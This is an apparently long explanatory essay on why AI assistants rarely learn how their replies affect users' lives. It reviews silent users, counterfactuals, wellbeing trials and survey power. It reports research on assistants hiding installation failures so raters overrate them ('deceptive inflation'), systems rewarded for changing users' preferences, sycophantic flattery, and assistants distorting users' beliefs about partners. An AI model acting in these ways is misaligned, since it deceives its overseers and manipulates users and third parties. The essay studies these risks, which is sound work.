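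Satisfied people often say nothing, too. In the conversations examined in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), only 1.25% of users' messages contained positive feedback, because people often leave once they have what they need. So when the woman closes the window without a word, she may be happy with the letter or may have given up on it. In a survey of ChatGPT users in *Constraining Participation* (2024), about 35% of those who explained why they had not submitted feedback hadn't known that they could, and 27% lacked the time or interest.

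Regret is especially likely to go unreported. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had acted against their own values with the assistant's help, using signs such as expressions of regret. They found this in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,600. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then came back to complain that "it wasn't me". The researchers consider their figure a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to say so. They also found people who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed. Most still held those beliefs, so they had no complaint to make.

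### What would have happened otherwise

Suppose the woman does return in spring, and rates her life at 5. The assistant still cannot tell what effect it had on her. That depends on the rating she would have given if something else had happened that night, which researchers call the counterfactual. With invented numbers:

| What she might have done that night | Her rating in spring | Effect of reply A, by comparison |
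|---|---|---|
| Received reply A (this happened) | 5 | |
| Received reply B | 6 | −1 |
| Called a friend | 5 | 0 |
| Lain awake alone | 3 | +2 |

Whether Reply A harmed her, made no difference or helped her a lot depends on what it is compared with, and nobody will ever observe the last three ratings. The friend has this problem too. He may learn that she is out of work, but not whether she would have resigned without his encouragement. He has known her for years, though, so he can at least make a reasonable guess.

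*Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (Tappin, 2026) argues that much research on chatbots neglects the choice of what to compare them with. It describes an experiment on loneliness in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. GPT-3 reduced loneliness about as much as the stranger did, while YouTube and sitting alone didn't reduce it. How helpful GPT-3 looks therefore depends on the comparison. The experiment did not include time with friends or family, which might have worked better than any of these.

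The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer choosing between replies A and B should compare them with each other. Someone who wants to know how chatbots affect society should compare chatbot use with what people would otherwise be doing, and Tappin thinks we need much better evidence about what that is. It may also change as more people use chatbots, because the friend the woman would have called may be unavailable while he talks to a chatbot.

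The question has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means no AI, a different version of the same AI, or advice from someone else.

Experiments can partly solve the problem. If developers randomly assign people to get reply A or reply B, the difference between the groups' later ratings estimates the average effect. It doesn't show the effect on any one person, and it requires later ratings, which developers seldom have.

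### People outside the conversation

The woman's letter also affects her manager and the colleagues who take over her work. None of them can rate the assistant's response, and the assistant has only her description of the situation. If her manager uses the same assistant and mentions his bad week, that conversation is in a separate account, and nothing links it to hers.

Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which the assistant called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. Some users ended relationships because of what it said. In conversations where the assistant risked distorting a user's view of reality, the most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Partners were not part of these conversations, so they could not dispute what the assistant said about their motives.

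Ordinary randomised experiments would miss this harm too, because they compare the users of two versions of a model, and the partner is in neither group. If one version made users slightly happier by encouraging them to blame others, it would win the test even if the people they blamed lost more than the users gained. These experiments also miss benefits to others, such as the relief of someone who receives an apology the assistant helped write.

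### What a rater cannot observe

Earlier theory about RLHF assumed that raters could see everything relevant to their judgement. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when raters can't. In one example, an assistant has two programs to install. The rater sees only a log of the results, and the assistant can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the failure.

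In Lang's model, the rater considers everything that might have happened and averages the values, weighted by how likely she thinks each possibility is:

apparent value of what she sees = sum of (her probability for each possibility × its true value)

Training then favours whatever has the highest apparent value. Suppose the second installation works half the time and, using invented numbers, a success is worth 6, skipping the installation 0, an open failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. An assistant that reports its failures averages 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5), or 0.5. One that hides them actually averages 0. But if the rater sees a silent log and thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure, she values that log at −0.6, so hiding appears to average 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6), or 2.7. Training would favour hiding unless she put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

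Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. If training favours other behaviour over the best behaviour, the system must be doing at least one of two things. It may be causing raters to overestimate it more than they would the best system, which the researchers call deceptive inflation. Or it may be sacrificing real value so that raters don't underestimate it, which they call overjustification. Neither requires an intention to deceive. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends his weekly hour with an adviser proving how hard he has worked, which leaves no time to plan what comes next. An assistant might make the same trade if it used most of its reply to show how well it had understood the woman's feelings.

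Even a developer who knew exactly what raters believed, and had unlimited ratings, might not be able to work out what they value. Suppose raters always think a resignation is equally likely to lead to a better job or to months of regret. Whether they value these outcomes at 10 and −10 or at 1 and −1, the average is 0. Their ratings would be identical, so no method could determine which values they hold from ratings alone. In other cases, including one of Lang's examples, raters see enough for their ratings to show what they value.

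These results come from mathematics and small computer experiments with artificial raters, so they show what training rewards, not how often real assistants end up this way. But someone rating marriage advice sees much less of what happens afterward than a programmer with an incomplete log does.

### When the person changes

An assistant can also change the person who rates it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a man called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He would rate the first one −100, but seeing it would make him a believer, and he would rate each later one +100. Showing him one at every step gives a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, while leaving him alone gives 0. A system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert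 him. Bob rates every step honestly, but the sum doesn't include how he would have rated the later steps before he changed.

Sticking to a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem, because a system that did so would keep Bob a believer if he started as one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and initially endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that followed his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that people may not want or was so cautious that the system couldn't act in many situations. Whether influence is acceptable also depends on facts that aren't in the ratings. Bob's ratings could equally describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson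 and loves the later ones, and few people would object to his teacher influencing him in this way.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) provides evidence that such changes can happen within weeks. The paper reports five studies with 3,075 participants in total, including one study that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people who had been talking to a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood. If people come to find their friends' company less satisfying, they could rate an assistant more highly partly because the alternatives seem worse.

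### Deciding which reply was responsible

Suppose the developer somehow learned that the woman's life satisfaction had fallen over six months in which the assistant sent her 400 replies. It would still have to work out which replies contributed, which reinforcement learning researchers call the credit assignment problem. The simplest approach blames every reply equally, so it would penalize a recipe for lentil soup as much as the encouragement to resign.

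With enough users, the effects of the recipes and the encouragement would eventually become distinguishable, since people who only got recipes would do no worse than before. But this takes a lot of data. If each reply independently raises or lowers her wellbeing by the same small amount, the other 399 replies will typically shift it by √399, or about 20, times that amount. Illness, money and family add far more noise. Some replies may also do harm only in combination. Anderson and colleagues cite families who described weeks of withdrawal, lost sleep and growing reliance on a chatbot before a breakdown, and these accounts rarely included a single catastrophic reply.

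A thumbs-up largely avoids the problem because it arrives immediately and applies to one reply. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore tends to rely on such signals, which are plentiful and easy to use, while the outcomes that matter are rare and noisy. A developer could sincerely care about users' lives and still train mainly on thumbs-ups, because those are what the method can learn from.

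### The argument about alignment myopia

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and four colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind (2026) turn these concerns into a general criticism of how developers train assistants. They define alignment myopia as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They divide wellbeing into four facets and argue that in each, AI brings benefits that people notice at once and harms that may build up slowly. The table separates the harms for which they cite studies of individual users from those they support mainly by argument.

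| Facet | Immediate benefit | Later cost with some evidence | Later cost that is mainly argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Less effort, faster work | Expertise eroded among cancer specialists over a year of AI use | People learn less and so add less to shared knowledge |
| Social | Advice and company | Less willingness to repair a quarrel | Norms of give and take weaken across society |
| Affective | Comfort and relief | Some users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot | Communities share grief and outrage less |
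| Identity and agency | Freedom to explore who one is | Users' self-image drifts towards the chatbot's personality | Society values whole groups of workers less |

Even the stronger evidence of harm does not show that preference-based training is to blame. The cancer specialists might have lost expertise by relying on any tool that did part of their job well, however it was trained. To test whether the training is responsible, researchers would need to compare models trained on immediate ratings with models trained on later outcomes, and follow their users for months. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause among several. They also say that long-term outcomes are hard to trace to a model's behaviour, because many other things also influence users. They cite some evidence of benefits too, including findings that AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness in people who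 already have a moderate social network.

Their claim that current methods could not detect these harms, even if they were real, needs less evidence than the rest of their argument. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months are slow and expensive, and their results usually arrive after developers have finished the model. Denton and colleagues want new ways of turning such results into training objectives. They warn against repeating the mistake made with recommender systems, the programs that choose posts and videos. When platforms realised that clicks were a poor guide, many switched to "long-term value" but measured it by whether users stayed, even though people may stay because they are addicted.

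Carroll's work raises a difficulty for the proposal. The system has a reason to convert Bob only when it looks beyond the next step. Carroll and colleagues show that under fairly weak conditions, a system that maximises people's ratings as they give them will have incentives to influence those people if its horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon can create other incentives to influence them. A longer view therefore helps only if the developer has also decided which changes in a person count as improvements. Denton and colleagues partly recognise this, noting that standards of wellbeing differ between cultures and that overriding what users want raises questions of paternalism.

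### How small an effect anyone could detect

To close some of these gaps, a developer could randomly assign people to one of two versions of a model and ask them months later how their lives are going. The number of people needed depends on d, the size of the effect in standard deviations of wellbeing.

With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(2/n). By the usual conventions, researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm in either direction. The effect then has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives:

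n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group. If the effect is a fifth as large, 0.02, it takes 25 times as many, or about 39,200.

In practice the developer needs to contact more people than this, ten times as many if only 10% reply. Noise in the answers raises the number further. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.7, noise spreads the scores out and shrinks the standardized effect from d to √0.7 × d, so the developer has to divide n by 0.7.

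| People to contact in each group | Effect of 0.1 | Effect of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies, no noise | 1,570 | 39,200 |
| Everyone replies, reliability 0.7 | 2,240 | 56,100 |
| 10% reply, no noise | 15,700 | 392,000 |
| 10% reply, reliability 0.7 | 22,400 | 561,000 |

Detecting the smaller effect would therefore require contacting more than 1.1 million people in total. Most university researchers could not do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could. Even then, the study would answer only one question about one change to a model, and developers change their models often.

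Low reply rates also cause a problem that surveying more people cannot fix. Suppose that in both groups half the people would rate their lives at 8 and half at 4, so the two versions are equally good. With the old version, 10% of everyone replies, and the average answer is 6. With the new version, the people at 4 feel let down and only 8% of them reply, while 10% of the people at 8 still do. The average answer rises to 6.2, which looks like an improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. This is more than five times the effect the developer was looking for, and it comes entirely from the difference in who replied.

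A small average effect can be important when many people experience it. In Powdthavee's survey data, the standard deviation of life satisfaction was about 2.2 points, so a loss of 0.02 standard deviations is about 0.04 points. No user would notice it. But across a billion users it adds up to roughly 43 million points, the same total as about 108 million people each losing 0.4 points, which is around the effect of losing a job. Adding the losses together assumes that a point means the same for everyone, which Bond and Lang would dispute. The same average could also come from 1% of users losing two standard deviations while everyone else was unaffected. A test that compares only averages cannot distinguish this from a small loss shared by all users.

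A harm that occurs in a small share of conversations can still be common when a product is widely used. Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the assistant confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000.

### Doctors, authors and teachers

Many people give advice without learning its results. A doctor in an emergency department may never see a patient again, teachers seldom hear how their pupils are doing at 40, and most authors never meet their readers. If we trust them anyway, it may seem unfair to distrust an AI assistant for lacking feedback.

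The objection is right that personal feedback isn't essential, and such feedback can even mislead. For centuries doctors bled their patients, saw many of them recover and credited the bleeding, because they couldn't see how the same patients would have done without it. Modern doctors rely less on their own patients and more on trials that others have run. Tappin notes that these trials usually compare a new drug with the existing treatment, since that is what patients would otherwise have received. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors also receive substantial ethical training, which emphasizes patients' autonomy and best interests. These principles apply even if the patient never reports back.

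Teachers see the same children for months, and the next teacher finds out what the children failed to learn. Authors get less feedback than teachers, but every reader gets the same book, so critics can quote a bad passage and argue about it in public. But the woman's conversation with the assistant is private, and someone else with the same problem may get different advice.

Most important, nobody automatically and repeatedly adjusts doctors, teachers or authors to raise their ratings. A closer comparison would be a doctor whose hospital changed her manner every night based on which remarks had pleased patients that day. She would need feedback about her patients' health much more than an ordinary doctor does, because the changes would steadily move her away from what she had learned in medical school.

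Developers also train models on written principles, which are a partial equivalent of professional ethics. Denton and colleagues object that these methods still mostly judge one reply at a time. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that its developer had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model still sometimes scored a reply higher when it was more likely to distort a user's beliefs or make a personal decision for them.

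## What trials have found about AI conversation and wellbeing

A few research groups have gone back to people weeks or months after they talked to an AI and asked how they were, which the woman's assistant can't do. In some of these studies, researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of conversation. Others followed people who chose for themselves how much to use a chatbot. If the heavy users in those studies turn out to be unhappier, the chatbot may have made them so, or they may have used it more because they were unhappy.

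### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran the trial closest to the woman's situation. Most of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In July 2025 they recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each person answered questionnaires, chatted with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and answered the questionnaires again right after the chat and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the follow-up.

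The researchers randomly assigned people to nine groups. In eight of them, people talked to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight groups differed in whether the model had instructions to stress safety, whether it had instructions to suggest concrete steps, and whether it had personal information such as the user's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about their hobbies.

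At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the hobby group, who had also received tips. People reported following career advice somewhat less often (65%) than health advice (73%), but even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had done what the model suggested. These figures are self-reported, but they suggest that a single conversation with a chatbot is enough to influence what people do about serious matters.

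Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing with ten questionnaires on topics including depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, sleep, mood, and feelings about work and social life. They combined the results into one score per person using factor analysis, which extracts what a set of answers has in common. One unit on such a score is usually about one standard deviation. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group, relative to their starting scores. Two to three weeks later, the difference was 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher.

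The early gap could have arisen without the advice upsetting anyone. People may have felt worse after going over their problems, or the hobby group may have enjoyed their chat. The researchers mostly favor the second explanation. The gap had almost closed by the follow-up.

People were slightly more likely to follow GPT-4o's advice when it had personal information about them (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it didn't), and those who received personalised advice scored 0.05 higher on wellbeing at the follow-up. But their wellbeing was almost identical to the hobby group's. Luettgau and colleagues think personalisation probably offset a negative effect of discussing problems rather than producing a real gain. An assistant that remembers months of conversation would have far more information about the user than this model did, so it might be more helpful, and also more persuasive when it is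 wrong.

According to the paper's full title, people readily follow the advice "but it does not improve their well-being". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that talking to GPT-4o about a problem was no better for people in the long run than talking to it about a hobby. Everyone in the trial talked to an AI, so the result would have been the same if both kinds of chat had helped people equally or harmed them equally. The hobby group was the right comparison for testing whether advice adds anything to friendly chat, but not whether the woman should open the assistant at all.

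People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. But in the hobby group, people who followed the tips also improved more than those who ignored them, by 0.17. Without that control group, a developer might have taken the first difference as proof that the advice worked. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow suggestions and start to feel better. Some may also have reported both because they thought the researchers hoped to hear it.

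### Four weeks of daily use

One conversation is a small part of most users' experience. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trial and a separate study of ordinary ChatGPT users.

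The researchers assigned people to one of three modes: text, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also assigned some people a personal topic each day, such as a treasured memory, and others a practical one, such as budgeting, while the rest could talk about whatever they liked. That made nine groups, averaging 109 people each. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning use that resembles an addiction.

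In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that neither the mode nor the task significantly affected any of the four outcomes. In their earlier summary, however, Phang and colleagues reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users "when controlling for usage duration", that is, after a statistical adjustment for how long each person had used the chatbot.

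That adjustment can create a difference where none exists, because the mode people were assigned may have influenced how long they chatted. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, and each group contains 50 lonely people who score 3 and 50 others who score 2. With text, only the lonely people chat a lot. Voice is more fun, so 25 of the others chat a lot too.

| Average loneliness (invented numbers) | Text | Voice |
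|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| People who chat a lot | 3.00 | 2.67 |
| People who chat little | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Among people who chat a lot, voice users could look less lonely even if voice changed nobody's feelings, because it may have led some cheerful people to become heavy users. It is unclear how much of the reported advantage arose this way, but the mode and task do seem to have affected use. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users. The unadjusted comparison between the randomised groups avoids this bias, and it showed no clear effect.

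On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks than at the start, but they also socialised less. Since everyone used ChatGPT, these changes could have come from the chatbot, the season, or taking part in a study.

Participants who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. The top tenth by usage, about 98 people, became significantly more dependent and less sociable. However, most participants did little more than the required five minutes a day, and those who chose to do far more probably differed from the rest in ways the questionnaires missed. The researchers also first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so they could not detect changes in the first few days.

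### Heavy users outside the laboratory

To study ordinary users, Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to detect signs of emotional involvement, such as affection towards the chatbot or a request for support. No human read the conversations. The team also surveyed just over 4,000 users.

Most people's conversations hardly ever showed such signs. Among roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, a small group accounted for most of them, and a few people showed certain signs in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, the signs became less frequent or stayed about the same for most of these users, but became more frequent for a minority. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something in these people's lives, such as a divorce, had caused the increase.

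The study shows developers where to look, but it measured how people talked to ChatGPT rather than their wellbeing. A user who tells ChatGPT about her grief every evening may be getting worse, or she may be recovering and finding the conversations helpful. The survey can't show which, because its questions were mostly about how people saw ChatGPT and it covered only those who chose to answer a pop-up.

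### A year with a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters who may play a friend, a partner or a therapist. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey. The researchers measured wellbeing with a questionnaire on thriving, which covered subjects such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging.

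The researchers found that how intensively people used the chatbots at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, after accounting for earlier wellbeing and later use. But intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who were using chatbots intensively at the second survey had somewhat lower wellbeing. Through this indirect link, someone whose early use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to score 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. Early intensive use also predicted that people would later use the chatbots more for companionship, including people who had not started out looking for a companion.

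Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots take time away from other people. More intensive use was associated with less time spent with others in person (−0.17), and more time with others was associated with higher wellbeing (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an association of about −0.02 between chatbot use and wellbeing through in-person time. An association of −0.06 remained after the researchers took in-person time into account, so in-person time accounts for less than a third of the total. This doesn't fit well with their statement that lower in-person contact mainly explains the association between chatbot use and lower wellbeing. The remaining −0.06 was not statistically significant, which is presumably why they set it aside, but that doesn't show that the association is zero.

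The order of events is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't say whether it had fallen since the first. A man who loses his job may see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more in the same month. He would fit the pattern even if the chatbot did him no harm, or was the only thing that helped.

### Where companions helped

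*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises several shorter experiments, which had more favourable results for AI companions. Talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including in a week-long study, and the main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. It helped more than writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant designed for tasks.

In another study, people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but not by as much as people who texted a randomly chosen human peer. The comparison somewhat favored the human peers, because the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Still, it is a better test than most of whether an AI companion can replace a person, because it compared the chatbot with regular human contact rather than with watching videos.

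In a six-week study, college students given a companion app designed for wellness ended up with better emotional and general wellbeing than students given no app, a comparison group that Luettgau's trial lacked. This is the clearest positive result among the longer studies. The result applies to an app built for wellness, and a comparison with no app can't show how much of the benefit came from the conversation. Students who receive a wellness app may expect to feel better, or may pay more attention to their sleep and mood because the study is about them.

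The main studies differ so much in design that a simple count of good and bad results would be misleading.

| Study | People | AI system | Duration | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | GPT-4o | One 20-minute chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Random: chat about hobbies with the same model | Combined score from ten questionnaires | 0.09 lower at first, no clear difference later |
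| Fang and colleagues | 981 who finished the trial | ChatGPT, text or voice | 4 weeks | Random: other modes and topics, always with AI | Loneliness, socialising, dependence, problematic use | No significant effect of mode or topic; heavier users did worse |
| Phang and colleagues, usage study | About 6,000 heavy users | ChatGPT voice mode | 3 months | None | Emotional signs in conversations | Steady or falling for most, rising for a minority |
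| Zhang and colleagues | 439 of 1,182 users | Character.AI | About 12 months | None: heavier against lighter users | Questionnaire on thriving | Slightly lower wellbeing with sustained use |
| Student study in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* | College students | Wellness companion app | 6 weeks | Students without the app | Emotional and general wellbeing | Improved |

The short experiments and the year-long panel don't necessarily conflict. A companion could relieve most people's loneliness for a week, while those who still use it heavily a year later are mostly people whose social lives were shrinking anyway. A week of relief might also make it easier to turn down an invitation, with the harm appearing only after many such weeks. To find out, researchers would have to assign a companion to some people and not to others, and follow both groups for a year.

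### Immediate ratings and later wellbeing

These studies partly test whether a developer can trust what people feel or say straight after a conversation. In Luettgau's trial, the immediate measure would have misled a developer. People felt better after chats about hobbies than after chats about problems, but the difference disappeared within weeks. A developer who trained a model to maximise mood at the end of each chat might teach it to steer the woman away from her job and towards her garden, with no lasting benefit to her.

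People who said right after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were much more likely to report later that they had. The immediate answers were therefore a good indication of what people would do, but gave little indication of whether it would help them.

Asking people later whether the advice helped is also an incomplete solution. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it gave ratings about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than those who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, and the two groups' average ratings were indistinguishable. People presumably answered sincerely, but they couldn't know how they would have felt after a different conversation. The ratings did agree with the wellbeing scores on personalisation. People who followed personalised advice found it slightly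 more helpful than people who followed general advice, and personalised advice was also associated with slightly higher wellbeing.

Sycophancy probably produces the widest gap between how much people like an AI and how it affects them, since people in Cheng's and Ibrahim's experiments liked flattering AI despite its effects on their relationships. In Luettgau's trial, people were more likely to follow advice when the AI flattered them, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers had not varied the flattery.

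Over a week, people felt heard during conversations with an AI and were less lonely afterwards, so the immediate and later results for loneliness agreed. Nobody has shown that they still agree over months.

### Who left before the end

Of the 2,539 people who joined the MIT and OpenAI trial, 61% did not complete it. In the Character.AI panel, 63% did not return. Those who left could include people a chatbot had badly hurt, as well as people who had lost interest.

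Zhang and colleagues compared the people who returned with those who didn't. Heavy users were less likely to come back, and so were people who had been happier at the start. The second survey therefore has too few of the heavy users it was meant to study. The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning from what is known about them and adjusts the results. It can deal with differences that show up in the first survey, but if people left because of something that happened during the year, it relies on assumptions that nobody can check.

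Much of this loss occurred because the researchers could not contact around 60% of the original participants, who were no longer active on Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Luettgau and colleagues used the same website and lost only 5%, perhaps because they waited weeks instead of a year and paid a higher hourly rate for the second session than for the first.

### Harm to a few people

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harm to individuals that an average would hide, using two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety. By the follow-up, about 6–8% of people in each group had moved into the range that suggests a clinical problem or had worsened by a meaningful amount. The rate was similar in the hobby group, which suggests that ordinary life or noise in such short tests caused most of these changes.

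The check was too coarse to rule out a small increase. The hobby group had about 256 people, so a rate of 7% means about 18 of them. If advice had pushed another two people in every hundred past the threshold, the difference would still have been well within what chance could produce. Smaller trials are even less able to detect an increase. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 participants, too few to reveal a rare harm.

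The most serious cases are rarer still. If conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality are as rare as Sharma and colleagues found, Luettgau's trial would have included about two. The trial also had a safeguard that ordinary users don't have: a second model screened every reply for harmful advice, and GPT-4o rewrote the flagged ones. Without this filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. The researchers kept to a single short conversation partly for ethical reasons, since encouraging someone in a crisis to talk to a chatbot all night could harm them.

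Reports of harm come mainly from outside the trials. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year. The commission also says there is little evidence so far that chatbot design causes emotional harm across the whole population. It recommends legislation anyway, because it considers the observed harms serious enough and thinks social media showed the danger of waiting for proof. Both factual claims can be true, since 50 cases can't show how often chatbots cause a crisis and even a trial of 2,000 people could miss a rare harm.

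### Old models and self-reports

Luettgau's trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already 14 months old when the trial began. Character.AI may have changed its models or rules during Zhang's study without the researchers knowing. A year-long study of a chatbot will nearly always describe a version that people no longer use. Newer models might give better advice or be harder to stop using, so researchers can't simply scale the old results up or down to estimate the effects of newer models. Findings about people, such as how readily they follow advice, will probably last longer than findings about any one model.

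All the trials also rely on self-reported outcomes. Comparing randomly assigned groups cancels out errors that affect both groups equally, such as polite overstatement, but only if the conversation doesn't change how people answer. A chatbot that keeps telling a user how well she is coping might lead her to give a higher rating without feeling any better, while one that helps her admit she is sad might lead her to give a lower one when nothing has got worse. Luettgau and colleagues could have detected this shift only by checking something besides the questionnaires, such as whether people who said they had followed the advice had actually changed jobs, seen a doctor or called their sister.

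## How a system can estimate its effects without direct feedback

If the woman never writes again, the developer will not find out how the resignation letter affected her. The developer can still estimate the effect from what she says that night, from other users who agree to a follow-up, or from a simulation of what might happen next. These estimates depend on assumptions that only real outcomes can test.

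### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the woman needs either a finished letter or a chance to talk about her day, and the assistant is 60% sure that she needs the letter. Score meeting her need as 1 and missing it as −1. If the assistant drafts the letter at once, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. It could instead ask whether she would like to talk first. If people answer such questions correctly 90% of the time, the expected score for doing what she says is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 for the time and annoyance of the question leaves 0.7.

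If the assistant is 95% sure that she needs the letter, drafting it has an expected value of 0.9. Out of 1,000 people in this position, 950 need the letter and 50 need to talk. If their answers are 90% accurate, 95 of the first group and 45 of the second will say they want to talk. Most of the people who say so (95 out of 140) would be better off with the letter. Since the assistant should draft the letter whatever she answers, asking just lowers the expected value by 0.1.

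| How sure the assistant is | Result without asking | Result with asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |

If the assistant's confidence is p, the accuracy of the answer is r and the penalty for asking is c, the gain from asking is 2(r − p) − c when p is below r, and −c otherwise. An overconfident assistant will therefore ask too rarely, and the same reasoning will seem to justify ignoring what people tell it. The gain also shrinks as answers become less accurate. If people who write "I'm fine" answered correctly only 65% of the time, an assistant that was 60% sure would gain nothing by asking them if c were 0.1 or more.

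Asking is more useful when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the woman is in danger, and that drafting the letter without noticing would count as a loss of 20 instead of 1. Drafting the letter straight away then has an expected value of 0.95 − 1, or −0.05, and treating her as an emergency has an expected value of −0.9. Asking her and believing her answer has an expected value of about 0.6, after subtracting the burden of the question. That value would still be about 0.2 if half the people in danger denied being in danger. The assistant should therefore ask even though it is 95% sure that she is safe.

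Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave this kind of reasoning a general form in their 2016 paper *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a person and a machine receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's goals, which she knows and the machine doesn't. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates it as it observes what she does. Asking her a question is useful whenever the answer might change what the machine does, whereas a machine with a fixed goal has no reason to ask what the goal should be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that the person can often do better by teaching the machine than by acting as if she were alone. For example, the woman might explain why she is leaving even though the letter won't mention it.

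The game assumes that the person knows her own goals, that they don't change, and that the machine has a roughly correct model of how they affect her behaviour. The woman may not know at midnight whether she wants to leave, and the assistant's reply may influence her decision. The machine also can't learn how her goals affect her behaviour just by watching her, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed. Even if the assumptions hold, the machine learns what she wants, which may not be what would make her life go well. She can't tell it how she will feel in spring, but people who resigned last year can say how they feel now.

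### Following up a few people to learn about many

A developer could learn about many users by following up a few of them. It would need a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts a later outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. For an assistant, the method might work like this:

1. The developer recruits a few thousand volunteers and asks them, a week after a conversation, about their mood, their sleep and whether they have talked to anyone else about the problem.
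2. Six months later, it asks the same people to rate their lives.
3. It fits a formula, the surrogate index, that predicts the later rating from the early answers.
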